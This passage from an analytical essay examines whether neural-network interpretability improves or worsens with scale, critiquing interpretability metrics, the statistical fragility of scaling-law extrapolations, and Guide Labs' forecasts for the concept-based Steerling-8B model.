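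Colin and colleagues designed two new tasks without this shortcut. Participants either clicked where they expected a feature to be active in a new image or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. They tested six vision transformers: two trained on labelled images, and four foundation models, which learn from broader data and serve many purposes. All four scored below the labelled-data model of the same size. On the clicking task, that model scored 86, and the foundation models scored between 71 and 79.7.

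They conclude that interpretability and capability are unrelated because no correlation with three vision benchmarks reached statistical significance, but six models are too few to establish this. The clicking score had a correlation of −0.48 with ImageNet accuracy, and a score for the written descriptions had a correlation of −0.77 with image segmentation. These results are compatible with either no relationship or a fairly strong tradeoff. The only direct comparison of size is between the two models trained on labels. The larger scored 86 on clicking and the smaller 80.3, but their descriptions fitted the images almost equally well.

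Computed measures show a different trend again. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) scored networks on how clear and how mixed their concepts looked, using formulas checked against human judgements. Among convolutional networks, the larger and more accurate ones usually scored as more interpretable. Vision transformers scored low, although they are a newer design.

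### Automated explanations of neurons

The early large study of language models was *Language models can explain neurons in language models* by Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI. Its scoring works much like AutoInterp. One model describes a neuron, and another uses the description to predict how active the neuron is on other text. The method needs no human judges, so the team could cover all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2.

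*Automated Interpretability*, a summary by the interpretability research group Bau Lab, says that the scores "plummet" as the model under study grows. This is the clearest negative trend in any of these studies, but the score also depends on the model that explains the neurons. OpenAI reported that the average score rose with a more capable explainer, and that even GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. If the explainer stays the same while the model under study grows, a falling score could mean that the neurons are harder to understand or only that they are harder for that explainer. A laboratory studying a frontier model would presumably use a frontier explainer, which the 2023 curve doesn't cover.

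The choice of unit matters even more. In one layer, single neurons scored 0.147 on average. Combinations of neurons found by searching for ones that were easy to explain averaged 0.718, as Bau Lab reports. The same layer can therefore look opaque or fairly readable depending on whether one scores single neurons or combinations of them.

AutoInterp, another automated score, moved the opposite way, rising with width in Korznikov and colleagues' small dense models. Those models differ only in width, while the ones in the OpenAI study also grew deeper. The scoring task also differs, since AutoInterp only requires predicting whether a passage activates the neuron. Either difference could explain the opposite trend.

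### The valley of confused abstractions

Perhaps some of these results disagree because they come from different parts of one curve. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability research team at OpenAI, suggested that interpretability first falls as models grow stronger, then rises, then falls again. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described this idea in the November 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*.

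Very simple models, such as a linear regression, are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones lack the capacity to express the concepts they need, so they rely on confused substitutes. Concepts become crisper as capacity grows. Olah's example was that the image classifier InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than the earlier AlexNet. He expected this improvement to last until about human-level performance, after which the concepts would still be crisp but increasingly alien to people, making models harder to interpret. Hubinger suspected that this later decline occurs because an unaided human is interpreting the model, and that with AI assistance, interpretability might level off or keep rising.

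The later post *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?* records a dispute over whether this hypothesis applies to language models. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, objected that tiny transformers are fairly easy to understand and large ones harder, the reverse of what Olah had seen in small image models. The post replies that both observations fit the curve if tiny transformers sit at its left end and today's large models are still in the valley. The hypothesis rules out little, because its horizontal axis, "model strength", has no unit, and so almost any local trend fits somewhere on the curve.

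Olah asked people not to take the graph too seriously. He had drawn it for a talk in about 2017 to convey an intuition. He based it on informal observations that a digit classifier with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and image models get gradually easier as they get larger. He offered several explanations besides confused concepts, including overfitting (memorising peculiarities of the training data), differences in superposition, and quirks of vision models. He thought superposition was the main reason language models are hard to understand.

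Olah's series ends with InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which is where the series of Zimmermann and colleagues begins. Olah saw interpretability improve up to that model, and Zimmermann and colleagues measured no improvement after it, so interpretability may peak there. Colin and colleagues suggest something similar for their foundation models, which may have developed "superhuman" features that work well but make little sense to people. But DINOv3, one of the most capable of the six models, is also among the more readable of the foundation models. Its training explicitly encourages features that respond to small regions of an image, so how a model was trained may matter more than how capable it is.

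A commenter on the later post proposed that the vertical axis show the amount of capability people understand rather than the proportion. People can understand nearly everything a tiny transformer does, but it does very little, so the amount they understand could rise with scale even while the proportion falls. Dravid and colleagues' counts and shares fit this pattern for single neurons, with no valley between 100 million and 30 billion parameters.

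### Are the measures valid?

A trend in interpretability scores is only worth extrapolating if the scores track understanding. One check is to score a network that has learned nothing. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (Heap et al., 2025) did this and found that automated scores for sparse-autoencoder features were nearly as high as on trained networks. A random network still passes on patterns in its input, and a feature that responds to one particular word is easy to describe whether or not the network uses it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov et al., February 2026) found a related problem, in which autoencoders with partly random components matched fully trained ones. If a score barely separates trained models from random ones, a flat trend across model sizes is weak evidence about whether larger models are as readable as small ones.

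The count of recurring neurons passes this check. The five Pythia sizes had between 51 and 143 matches before training, with no clear trend with size, and between 517 and 5,178 after training.

Explanations can also fail direct tests. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked whether the neurons that Bills and colleagues had explained were active on all and only the text the explanations described. They also intervened on the neurons to test whether the model used them to represent the stated concept. Even the most confident explanations had high error rates and "little to no causal efficacy". An October 2026 paper, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, describes the interpretation of sparse-autoencoder features as still mostly correlational, meaning researchers look at what activates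 a feature but seldom at what changing it does.

Measures that count parts of a network have their own problem, because the result can depend on which parts are counted. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained vision transformer. It then searched the original and pruned models for the circuits behind their decisions about each of 100 image classes, using much the same method as Gao and colleagues. The pruned models' circuits were about three and nine times smaller than the original's when measured in weights, but only because the whole network had fewer weights. They were slightly larger when measured in nodes. The original model's circuits used 15.0 per cent of all nodes on average, and those of the main pruned models used 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points more.

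Even the node count depends on the procedure. When nodes are removed, a standard rescaling step in the network amplifies the ones that remain. Unless the experimenter limits this effect, the pruned circuits look smaller than the original's, which reverses the conclusion.

This matters for the weight-sparse transformers because Gao and colleagues count connections, which become fewer as weights are removed. Unlike Zhang, however, they imposed sparsity during training, so the network could adapt to having few connections. Fewer connections also mean less to trace, whatever the reason. But a lower count alone doesn't show that the underlying computation is simpler.

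### What causal tests support

Zhang also found evidence in favour of circuits. In a model pruned without retraining, restoring the weights removed from a class's own circuit undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less. The circuits therefore contain what the model's decisions depend on, even if their size is a poor guide to simplicity.

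Dravid and colleagues report causal evidence for recurring neurons as well, finding that disabling them as a group sharply degrades a model. They also tested two neurons, one recurring and one not, that both seemed to respond to JavaScript, judging by the text that activated them most. They used each neuron as a filter to pick out the JavaScript from new data, a collection of code in six programming languages. The recurring neuron had an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect. The non-recurring neuron scored 0.09, barely above random selection at 0.06.

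The most demanding test so far applies to individual weights. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current word is `import` or `from`". They then kept the weight on only where the rule applied. A rule passes if this restores at least 75 per cent of the lost performance, if keeping the weight on only where the rule does not apply restores at most 25 per cent, and if the rule covers no more than half of the text. In the strictest version, the rule must also hold up reliably across ten new samples of text.

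| Model | Weights explained, on the text used to write the rule | Weights explained, strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The share of nonzero weights that are explained is 1.6 times as high in the sparse model as in the dense one on the lenient test, and more than six times as high on the strict test. Much of what looked readable in the dense models was an accident of the text sample. These results support the claim that sparse training makes models more readable, and because the measure covers only nonzero weights, it doesn't reward a model just for having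 fewer of them.

The rates are much less certain than the models' ranking. Using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the four models stayed in the same order. A curve that combines studies using different rule-writing models could therefore show a trend caused entirely by that difference. The rules also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes, and they can express only simple patterns in nearby words. A larger model that relies more on meaning and long-range context might score lower just because the rules can't express those patterns. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only small models, and they name larger sparse models as the next step.

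## How uncertain is a curve fitted to small models?

Even if an interpretability score tracks understanding, a forecast for a frontier model also depends on the curve fitted to the scores. Mack and colleagues' estimate of the tax is based on two model sizes, and Korznikov and colleagues' law on 35 models. Ordinary scaling laws are often based on little data too. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers, and most of those that reported how many data points they used had fewer than 50.

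The number of points needed to fit a curve depends on the number of constants in its formula. A power law without a floor has two constants, so it can fit any two points exactly, leaving no data to test it. A power law with a floor has three, so infinitely many versions of it pass through the same two points.

### Extrapolating from two ParityTransformers

Mack and colleagues don't extrapolate their tax to frontier scale, but the calculation is easy. If the token overhead, 9.4 at 205 million parameters and 6.7 at 1.3 billion, follows a power law in the number of parameters, its exponent is

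b = ln(6.7 / 9.4) / ln(1,300 / 205) = −0.339 / 1.847 ≈ −0.18

One trillion parameters is 769 times 1.3 billion, so the forecast is 6.7 × 769^(−0.18), or about 2. An interpretable trillion-parameter model would need only about twice as many tokens as a dense one.

However, the losses behind the two overheads match only to within 1 per cent, and the mismatches go in opposite directions. At the small size, the dense model reached 3.135 nats and the two-level ParityTransformer 3.158, because the team had stopped the dense model to match a version with three levels of features. The dense model could have matched the two-level version with fewer tokens, so the overhead of 9.4 is too low. At the large size, the dense model reached only 2.828 nats, compared with 2.808 for the ParityTransformer. It would have needed more tokens to match, so the overhead of 6.7 is too high.

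Correcting for this requires the slope of loss against tokens. Nobody has published it for these models, but the Chinchilla formula gives a rough value. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted that formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) and got a token term of 2,085/D^0.366. Between 2 and 3 billion tokens, each extra 1 per cent of tokens lowers this term by a little under 0.003 nats, so 0.02 nats corresponds to roughly 8 per cent more tokens. The corrected overheads are 9.4 × 1.08 ≈ 10.2 and 6.7 / 1.08 ≈ 6.2. The exponent becomes −0.27, and the forecast becomes 6.2 × 769^(−0.27), or about 1, which means no tax.

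An 8 per cent correction halves the forecast because extrapolation magnifies errors. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from 1.3 billion to a trillion parameters is 3.6 times the distance between the two models. A 1 per cent error in the small model's overhead therefore changes the forecast by about 3.6 per cent, and the same error in the large model's overhead changes it by about 4.6 per cent.

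Random variation between training runs is magnified in the forecast in the same way. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained small models with seven random seeds each to see how much the loss varied. For losses near 3 nats, they estimated a standard deviation of about 0.002 nats on one dataset and 0.01 on another. If the losses of the four models used to calculate the two overheads vary as much, this variation alone gives the forecast a standard error of roughly 6 to 30 per cent.

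The largest problem is the amount of training data. Both ParityTransformers were trained on 20 billion tokens, so they had very different amounts of data per parameter. Extending a line through these two points keeps the data at 20 billion tokens as the parameter count grows, so the forecast of 1 or 2 applies to a model nobody would build, with a trillion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

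A forecast for a realistic model needs an assumption about how the cost of the bottleneck depends on data. Suppose that, at a given model size, the bottleneck adds the same number of nats however long the training lasts. This would be reasonable if the bottleneck limits what the model can represent. The refitted Chinchilla term then gives the following steps:

1. At 20 billion tokens, the token term is 0.356 nats. The dense models match the ParityTransformers when their token terms are 0.830 (small) and 0.692 (large). The bottleneck therefore costs 0.474 nats at the small size and 0.336 at the large one.
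2. A power law through these two costs gives 0.098 nats at a trillion parameters.
3. With 20 tokens per parameter, the trillion-parameter ParityTransformer sees 20 trillion tokens, and its token term is 0.028. A dense model matches it with a token term of 0.028 + 0.098 = 0.126, which takes only 0.34 trillion tokens. The overhead is about 60.

| What follows a power law | Overhead at 205 million | Overhead at 1.3 billion | Forecast at 1 trillion |
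|---|---|---|---|
| The overhead, as published | 9.4 | 6.7 | 2 |
| The overhead, after matching the losses | 10.2 | 6.2 | 1 |
| The extra loss, with 20 billion tokens | 10.2 | 6.2 | 2 |
| The extra loss, with 20 trillion tokens | 10.2 | 6.2 | 60 |

The last three rows give identical values at both measured sizes, so the measurements can't rule out any of them. Yet their forecasts range from no tax to one that would make the design unaffordable. None is a serious prediction, and the last depends heavily on an untested assumption. The small dense model didn't finish its training schedule, which widens the range further. If the overhead at that size were 21, as it might have been with a completed schedule, the simple power law would forecast an overhead of 0.1, meaning the interpretable model would learn from a tenth of the data. That is hard to believe, and it suggests a power law with no floor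 is the wrong formula for a tax.

### A narrow interval around one formula

Korznikov and colleagues had enough models to put error bars on their constants, and their law, L = 1.696·M^(−0.038)·K^(−0.015), looks well determined. The 95 per cent interval is −0.041 to −0.034 for the width exponent and −0.018 to −0.013 for the sparsity exponent. Even at the extremes of both intervals, a model with one-eighth as many active neurons needs between 1.9 and 3.0 times the width to keep L the same.

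The bootstrap is a common way to compute such an interval. The researcher draws 35 models at random from the original 35, allowing repeats, and refits the formula to this sample. They repeat this thousands of times and report the range that contains 95 per cent of the refitted values. The interval shows how much the result depends on which models were in the sample. But every refit uses the same formula, so if the true curve has a different shape, all the refits are wrong in the same way, and the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true value. Intervals from standard regression theory have the same limitation.

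The law for the Sparse Transformer has no floor, although text is never perfectly predictable. The table below compares the law at K = 8 with an invented alternative, 1.2 + 0.444·M^(−0.187), which has a floor of 1.2 nats.

| Width multiplier M | 1 | 8 | 64 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published law, no floor | 1.644 | 1.519 | 1.404 | 1.08 |
| Alternative, floor of 1.2 | 1.644 | 1.501 | 1.404 | 1.26 |

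Across the grid's range of widths, the two curves differ by at most 0.02 nats, slightly less than the published law's error on the team's own main model. At a thousand times the greatest width, the curves are 0.18 nats apart. Varying the width exponent across its interval changes the published law's forecast only from 1.04 to 1.13, well below the alternative's 1.26.

Korznikov and colleagues chose their formula because the table of losses is very close to a product of one factor for width and one for sparsity. But the losses vary so little across the grid that adding the two effects would give almost the same table. A product also leaves open how the width factor behaves at larger widths, which a forecast needs.

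The intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from using one random seed for all 35 models. Sharing a seed makes comparisons within the grid cleaner, because some of the random variation is common to all the models, but it hides how much the exponents would change with another seed.

The other is dead neurons. Extrapolating towards large, readable models means moving towards high width and strong sparsity, the part of the grid where training works worst. The model with M = 64 and K = 8 has 16,384 neurons per layer, but 22.9 per cent of them are dead, even though the training procedure resets inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. That leaves about 12,600 working neurons, roughly the total in a model with M = 49. If the dead share kept rising with width, much of any further width would be wasted, and the exponent would overstate the benefit of width because it comes mostly from narrower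 models without this problem. Better training might remove the problem, but the fitted law can't be used to tell whether it would, either.

### Picking the best runs

Researchers build a capability-interpretability frontier by keeping the best models and discarding the rest. This selection adds its own bias, because some of the models they keep are there partly by luck. If ten runs have the same true loss and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, then on average the best of the ten will look about 0.015 nats better than it really is, compared with only 0.006 nats for the best of two.

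Luck can tilt a trend because small runs take less compute, so a team can do many more of them. The small end of the frontier then benefits more from luck than the large end. With few large runs, the team also tries fewer settings at that scale, so its best large model is probably further from what the design could achieve. Both effects make the frontier seem to improve more slowly with scale than it does.

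Whether the tax is overestimated or underestimated depends on which design gets more attempts. A team that tries twenty versions of its own design and two dense baselines will probably underestimate it.

Interpretability scores can be much noisier than losses. The AutoInterp scores that Korznikov and colleagues report have 95 per cent intervals of about ±0.05. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of ten equally readable models would score about 0.04 too high by luck. This is as large as the difference between their two narrower dense models, whose intervals overlap. Retraining the chosen models with a new seed and scoring a new sample of neurons would remove most of this bias with modest extra compute.

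### Unequal tuning: Kaplan against Chinchilla

The best-documented failure of a fitted curve concerns ordinary models. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted a power law relating the best model size to the compute budget, with an exponent of 0.88, or 0.73 after adjusting for batch size (the amount of text per training step). In 2022, the Chinchilla study by Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found an exponent of 0.50. Given 1,000 times more compute, the best model would be 155 times larger with an exponent of 0.73, but 32 times larger and trained on far more text with an exponent of 0.50. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. The Chinchilla model then outperformed larger models trained with similar compute.

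Porian and colleagues found out why the two studies disagreed. They analysed more than 900 training runs of models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting from a set-up close to Kaplan's and correcting it step by step. These are their results on one of two datasets, where R² is the share of the variation that the fitted line explains.

| Set-up | Exponent | 95% interval | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
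| Close to Kaplan's | 0.835 | 0.82 to 0.85 | 0.999 |
| Counting the final layer's compute | 0.706 | 0.69 to 0.72 | 0.998 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.993 |
| Also matching learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 | 0.56 to 0.59 | 0.998 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each size, without decay | 0.497 | 0.49 to 0.50 | 0.997 |

Every row shows a nearly perfect straight line with a narrow interval. Someone who had only the first row would have no statistical reason to doubt that line.

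The errors that mattered most were all larger in small models. Kaplan's parameter count left out the final layer, which does about 90 per cent of the computation in the smallest model and under 10 per cent in the largest. The warm-up, when the size of each update gradually rises, lasted for 1.57 billion tokens regardless of model size, and many small models should have finished training before it ended. A fixed batch of about half a million tokens also left the best small models with only a few hundred updates. Correcting the learning-rate decay, which shrinks the updates as training goes on, changed the exponent very little, although Hoffmann and colleagues had suspected it.

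Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a partly similar explanation using a different method. They simulated the Chinchilla study at small scale without the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, and got an exponent close to Kaplan's.

The same kind of error could easily produce a false trend in the interpretability tax. In Porian and colleagues' experiments, shortening the warm-up and tuning the optimiser each improved the loss by up to 0.5 nats at the smallest compute budgets, and by very little at the largest. An improvement of 0.5 nats is as large as the whole increase in loss from the parity bottleneck in the calculation above. Researchers know far less about how to train interpretable designs than ordinary transformers. If their recipe suits large models better than small ones, the tax will seem to shrink with scale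 even if the true tax is constant. If the small dense baseline is badly tuned, the tax will seem to grow with scale.

Mack and colleagues trained their small ParityTransformer at twice the peak learning rate of the small dense model. The two designs may well need different rates, but the comparison is fair only if each rate is about equally close to the best one for its design.

Porian and colleagues also found that, once they had tuned each model size, a power law with a floor fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget. It also predicted the loss of a run with about three times more compute than the fit had covered. The curves from the poorly tuned set-ups extrapolated badly. If a curve fails to predict even the next model up, bad tuning may be the cause.

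### When the fit itself goes wrong

The Chinchilla study also had an error in how it fitted constants to its finished runs. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of its more than 400 data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published plot, and fitted the same formula to them. They got a loss floor of 1.82 nats instead of 1.69, and a token exponent of 0.366 instead of 0.285.

Besiroglu and colleagues had become suspicious partly because of the error bars. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates model size to compute. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the interval should be about 50 times wider, and that one so narrow would take some 600,000 training runs. A lead author on the Hoffmann team later explained that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. This made the numbers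 so small that the program stopped before reaching the best fit. It also stopped early in every bootstrap refit, so the constants hardly moved from where they started and the interval came out very narrow.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* repeated the check in 2026 and got a similar result, an interval about 0.045 wide. It also reproduced the narrower interval by starting each refit from the finished fit, a common shortcut.

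The two sets of constants predict almost the same loss at moderate scale. For a model with a billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, both give 2.53 nats. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the original constants give 1.79 and the corrected ones 1.88. A model would reach 1.88 with about one-fiftieth of that compute under the original formula. The correction did not overturn the study's main conclusion, that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate, because two other methods in the same study supported it.

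One of those methods fits a parabola, for each compute budget, to the losses of models of different sizes and takes the lowest point as the best size. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that, because the true curve isn't a parabola, this lowest point is generally in the wrong place even when the data contain no noise, unless loss falls equally fast with parameters and with tokens. When applied to the published runs behind Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimates the best number of training tokens by about 60 per cent at the scale of the largest model. They estimate that this error wastes 6.5 per cent of the training compute. More runs of the same kind would narrow the error bars but not remove this bias.

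Even a correct formula, carefully fitted, leaves a wide range of forecasts. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the two-variable Chinchilla formula in the standard way to each of four published sets of ordinary training runs, including those for Llama 3. They then searched for other constants that fitted the runs at least as well, and compared the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits at 300 times the largest training compute. The two forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 in the best case and 146 in the worst.

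Some of that spread arises because the standard procedure doesn't find the best fit. Its error was 2 to 180 per cent above the minimum. To separate this problem from real ambiguity, Mlodozeniec and Frei wrote an algorithm that divides the space of possible constants into boxes, computes the smallest error possible in each box, and discards the boxes where that error is too high. The remaining boxes must contain every good fit. On an artificial dataset, they found two fits within 1 per cent of the minimum error whose forecasts still differed by a factor of 74.6 in compute. This is probably because a curve that falls steeply towards a higher floor can look the same over a limited range as one that falls gently towards a lower floor.

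These ranges are for one formula and one run per model, so accounting for other formulas and seeds would widen them. They also stop at 300 times the measured compute, while GPT-6 Astra used about 13,000 times as much as Steerling-8B. But the tax compares two curves, so errors that affect both in the same way would partly cancel. Nobody has computed such a range for an interpretable model and its dense baseline together, so the size of this effect is unknown. If the errors were independent, the range for the tax would be wider than for either curve alone.

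Readers often can't check a published law for these problems. Of the 51 papers in the survey by Li and colleagues, 45 give a fitted law, but only 28 describe how they fitted a curve and 19 provide analysis code. Only 13 report training a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how many orders of magnitude a law can extrapolate beyond its data.

Korznikov and colleagues have released all 35 of their models, with snapshots at every tenth of training, so anyone can refit their losses with a floor. This could show how many different formulas fit the losses about equally well, but choosing between them would require a larger model.

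## Has an extrapolation of such a curve been checked against a larger model?

Researchers have checked one extrapolation of this kind against a much larger model. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs fitted curves to small language models and used them to forecast the loss and interpretability of Steerling-8B. The largest training runs in the fit used 3.09 × 10^20 operations, and training Steerling-8B took about 250 times as many. Guide Labs builds and releases interpretable models, so it has a stake in the outcome.

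The fitted range is narrower than the three orders of magnitude Madsen and colleagues report for their study. The budgets for the interpretable models start at 10^19 operations, so they span a factor of 31, or one and a half orders of magnitude. The forecast extends 2.4 orders of magnitude beyond the largest of these budgets, and GPT-6 Astra is a further 4.1 orders of magnitude above Steerling-8B.

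### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. The training procedure hides some of the tokens in a text at random, and the model learns to fill them in. For each token position, its layers produce a list of 4,096 numbers called the hidden state. An ordinary model passes this list straight to the output layer, which scores every possible token. In Steerling-8B, a concept module first splits it into three parts:

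hidden state = known concepts + discovered concepts + residual

The known part is a weighted sum of directions for 33,732 concepts from a fixed library, which Guide Labs compiled by having language models tag documents. The discovered part is a similar sum for 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns. The residual is whatever remains. Because the output layer is linear, a token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts. A score of 6 for the word "goal" might consist of 4 from known concepts such as football, 1.5 from discovered concepts and 0.5 from the residual.

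The residual is important for capability because it equals the hidden state minus the other two parts. The three parts therefore add up to the original hidden state, and the finished model predicts from the same numbers as it would without the module. The constraint acts during training, when extra loss terms shape the concepts and training randomly blanks out some of the residual to discourage the model from relying on it.

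Guide Labs also tried removing the residual in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss was higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of sentence completion, levelled off at about 0.31 instead of 0.36 (guessing scores 0.25). The team kept the residual, partly because nobody knew how the performance gap would grow with scale. The forecasts therefore apply to a design that includes the residual, which nobody can interpret.

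### What the four measures capture

Madsen and colleagues track four properties of the module:

- *Concept loss* is the error in detecting which library concepts a passage contains. Lower is better.
- *Independence loss* measures the linear overlap between the known and discovered parts, which should carry different information. Lower is better.
- *Concept contribution* is the share of a token's score that comes from known and discovered concepts instead of the residual, ignoring plus and minus signs.
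- *Concept alignment* is the rating from 1 to 5, by a language model, of how well the words a concept promotes fit its label.

The first two are also terms in the training objective, and another term pushes the residual towards zero, which raises the contribution. Larger models usually do better at what they are trained to do, so some improvement in these three is expected and is weak evidence that people would find a larger model easier to understand. Alignment is more informative because the main training run has no loss term for it.

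Two of the definitions can also give misleading scores. If known concepts add 5 to a token's score, discovered concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91 per cent, although the concepts cancel out and the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution. Independence loss depends on the size of the vectors as well as their overlap, so halving the length of both parts would divide it by 16 without making them any more distinct.

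In a small test covering 34 concepts, people saw only a concept's characteristic words and rated how well a label fit them. The library's labels scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

### Fitting the curves

The study compares four families of models. Two are autoregressive, meaning that they predict the next token in the usual way, with and without the concept module. The other two are diffusion models, again with and without it. The forecast for Steerling-8B uses the diffusion family with the module, and the fitting went as follows:

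1. At each of four compute budgets, the team trained four to six model sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that the total compute was about equal.
2. They estimated the best loss at each budget with a parabola, as in the Chinchilla study.
3. They drew a power law without a floor through these four losses.
4. They fitted the two-variable Chinchilla formula to all the runs together.
5. For each interpretability measure, they fitted a power law in compute with a floor or ceiling, again using all the runs.

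They then read off the value of each curve at Steerling-8B's scale.

### The loss forecast

The two-variable formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and Steerling-8B reached 2.72. The power law predicted 2.25, an error about four times as large. The power law's exponent implies a loss of about 3.34 at the largest of the small budgets, so a forecast of no further improvement would have missed by about 0.62 nats, compared with 0.11 for the two-variable formula.

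An error of 0.11 nats still corresponds to a large difference in compute. The fitted floor is 1.94 nats, so the forecast distance above the floor falls from about 1.40 to 0.67 nats over the 250-fold increase in compute. At that rate, the curve reaches the observed loss of 2.72 at roughly a third of the compute Steerling-8B used. If the forecast of an interpretable model's loss is off by this much and the forecast for its dense counterpart is exact, the estimated tax is off by a factor of about three.

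The result also depends on how the loss is defined. A diffusion model has no exact equivalent of next-token loss, so researchers estimate an upper bound by hiding tokens at various rates. When Madsen and colleagues tried four ways of doing this on their ordinary diffusion models, the fitted loss floors ranged from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. The forecast and the measured value use the same method, so they can be compared with each other, but not with the losses of next-token models.

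The forecast was also not made public beforehand. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced the finished model in February, and the company published the fits in June. The fits exclude Steerling-8B, but the team could have known the model's result when it chose which formula to emphasise. Its main estimates of how loss falls with compute come from the power law, while the headline forecast comes from the two-variable formula. Madsen and colleagues report both results, so readers can see how much the choice matters.

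### The interpretability forecasts

The table compares Steerling-8B with three forecasts. The "no change" column gives the compute-only curve's value at the largest compute budget among the small models, calculated from the published constants. The "size and data" column comes from a finer fit that Guide Labs added in August 2026.

| Measure | No change | Compute only | Size and data | Steerling-8B |
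|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | about 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | about 7.1 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | about 0.82 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment (higher is better) | about 3.6 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues count three of the four compute-only forecasts as accurate and describe the miss on independence loss as favourable, because the model did better than predicted. Comparing the forecasts with a forecast of no change nearly reverses the ranking. The curve was most useful for independence loss, where it predicted a large fall and one occurred. Its error was 0.04 for contribution and 0.10 for alignment, compared with about 0.05 and about 0.2 for a forecast of no change.

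The match on concept loss means very little. The score is an average over 33,732 concepts, nearly all of them absent from any one passage, so every model scores close to zero. The small models range from roughly 0.0022 to 0.0028. Madsen and colleagues report that the forecast was within 0.0004 of the true value, an error that could be more than half of that range.

The compute-only curves also fit the small models loosely, explaining between 49 and 75 per cent of the variation among them. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes much of the remaining variation to how each compute budget was split between parameters and tokens, which these curves leave out. Fitting parameters and tokens separately raises the explained share to between 62 and 94 per cent.

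In the finer fit, concept detection and independence improve mainly with more parameters, alignment improves mainly with more text, and contribution depends on both. No single split of a compute budget between parameters and text is therefore best for all four measures. With a fixed budget, a laboratory would train a smaller model on more text to get well-labelled concepts, or a larger model on less text to get cleanly separated ones.

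But fitting the small models better did not make the forecasts better overall. The finer fit was slightly closer on contribution, but its error on alignment was about twice as large, no better than assuming no change. It was also too optimistic on independence loss by a factor of 2.5, so the larger model did worse on that measure than the finer fit predicted, but better than the other formula predicted. Guide Labs' August post mentions only the favourable comparison.

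The two fits disagree even more about larger scales. The compute-only curve for contribution approaches 1, which would mean that nearly all of each prediction passes through concepts. The finer curve levels off at 0.864, slightly below the value Steerling-8B has already reached. For alignment, the compute-only curve has the lower ceiling, at 3.92 compared with 5 for the finer curve. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that the small models' results curve too little to locate several of these limits.

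### Differences in the training recipe

Steerling-8B differs from the small models in more than size. The small models were trained only on real web text, while Steerling-8B's training data also included synthetic questions and answers, academic papers, mathematics and code. It processed ten times as many tokens per update and used a different schedule for hiding tokens. A good forecast despite these differences could mean that the curves are robust or that some errors happened to cancel, and one target model is not enough to tell which.

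The main training run, on 1.2 trillion tokens, deviated from the smooth curves. Alignment rose to nearly 4 in the first third and then fell back to 3.73. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run and then climbed to about 2.7, while concept loss rose slowly. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak.

Guide Labs blames the schedule for most of this, because it hid more than half of the tokens late in the run. At the same time, the procedure was replacing the model's own concept predictions with the correct labels less often. The choice of schedule was also an extrapolation from small models, and it failed. The team had tested the schedule on 1.5-billion-parameter models, where it gave a slightly lower loss and showed no sign of these problems.

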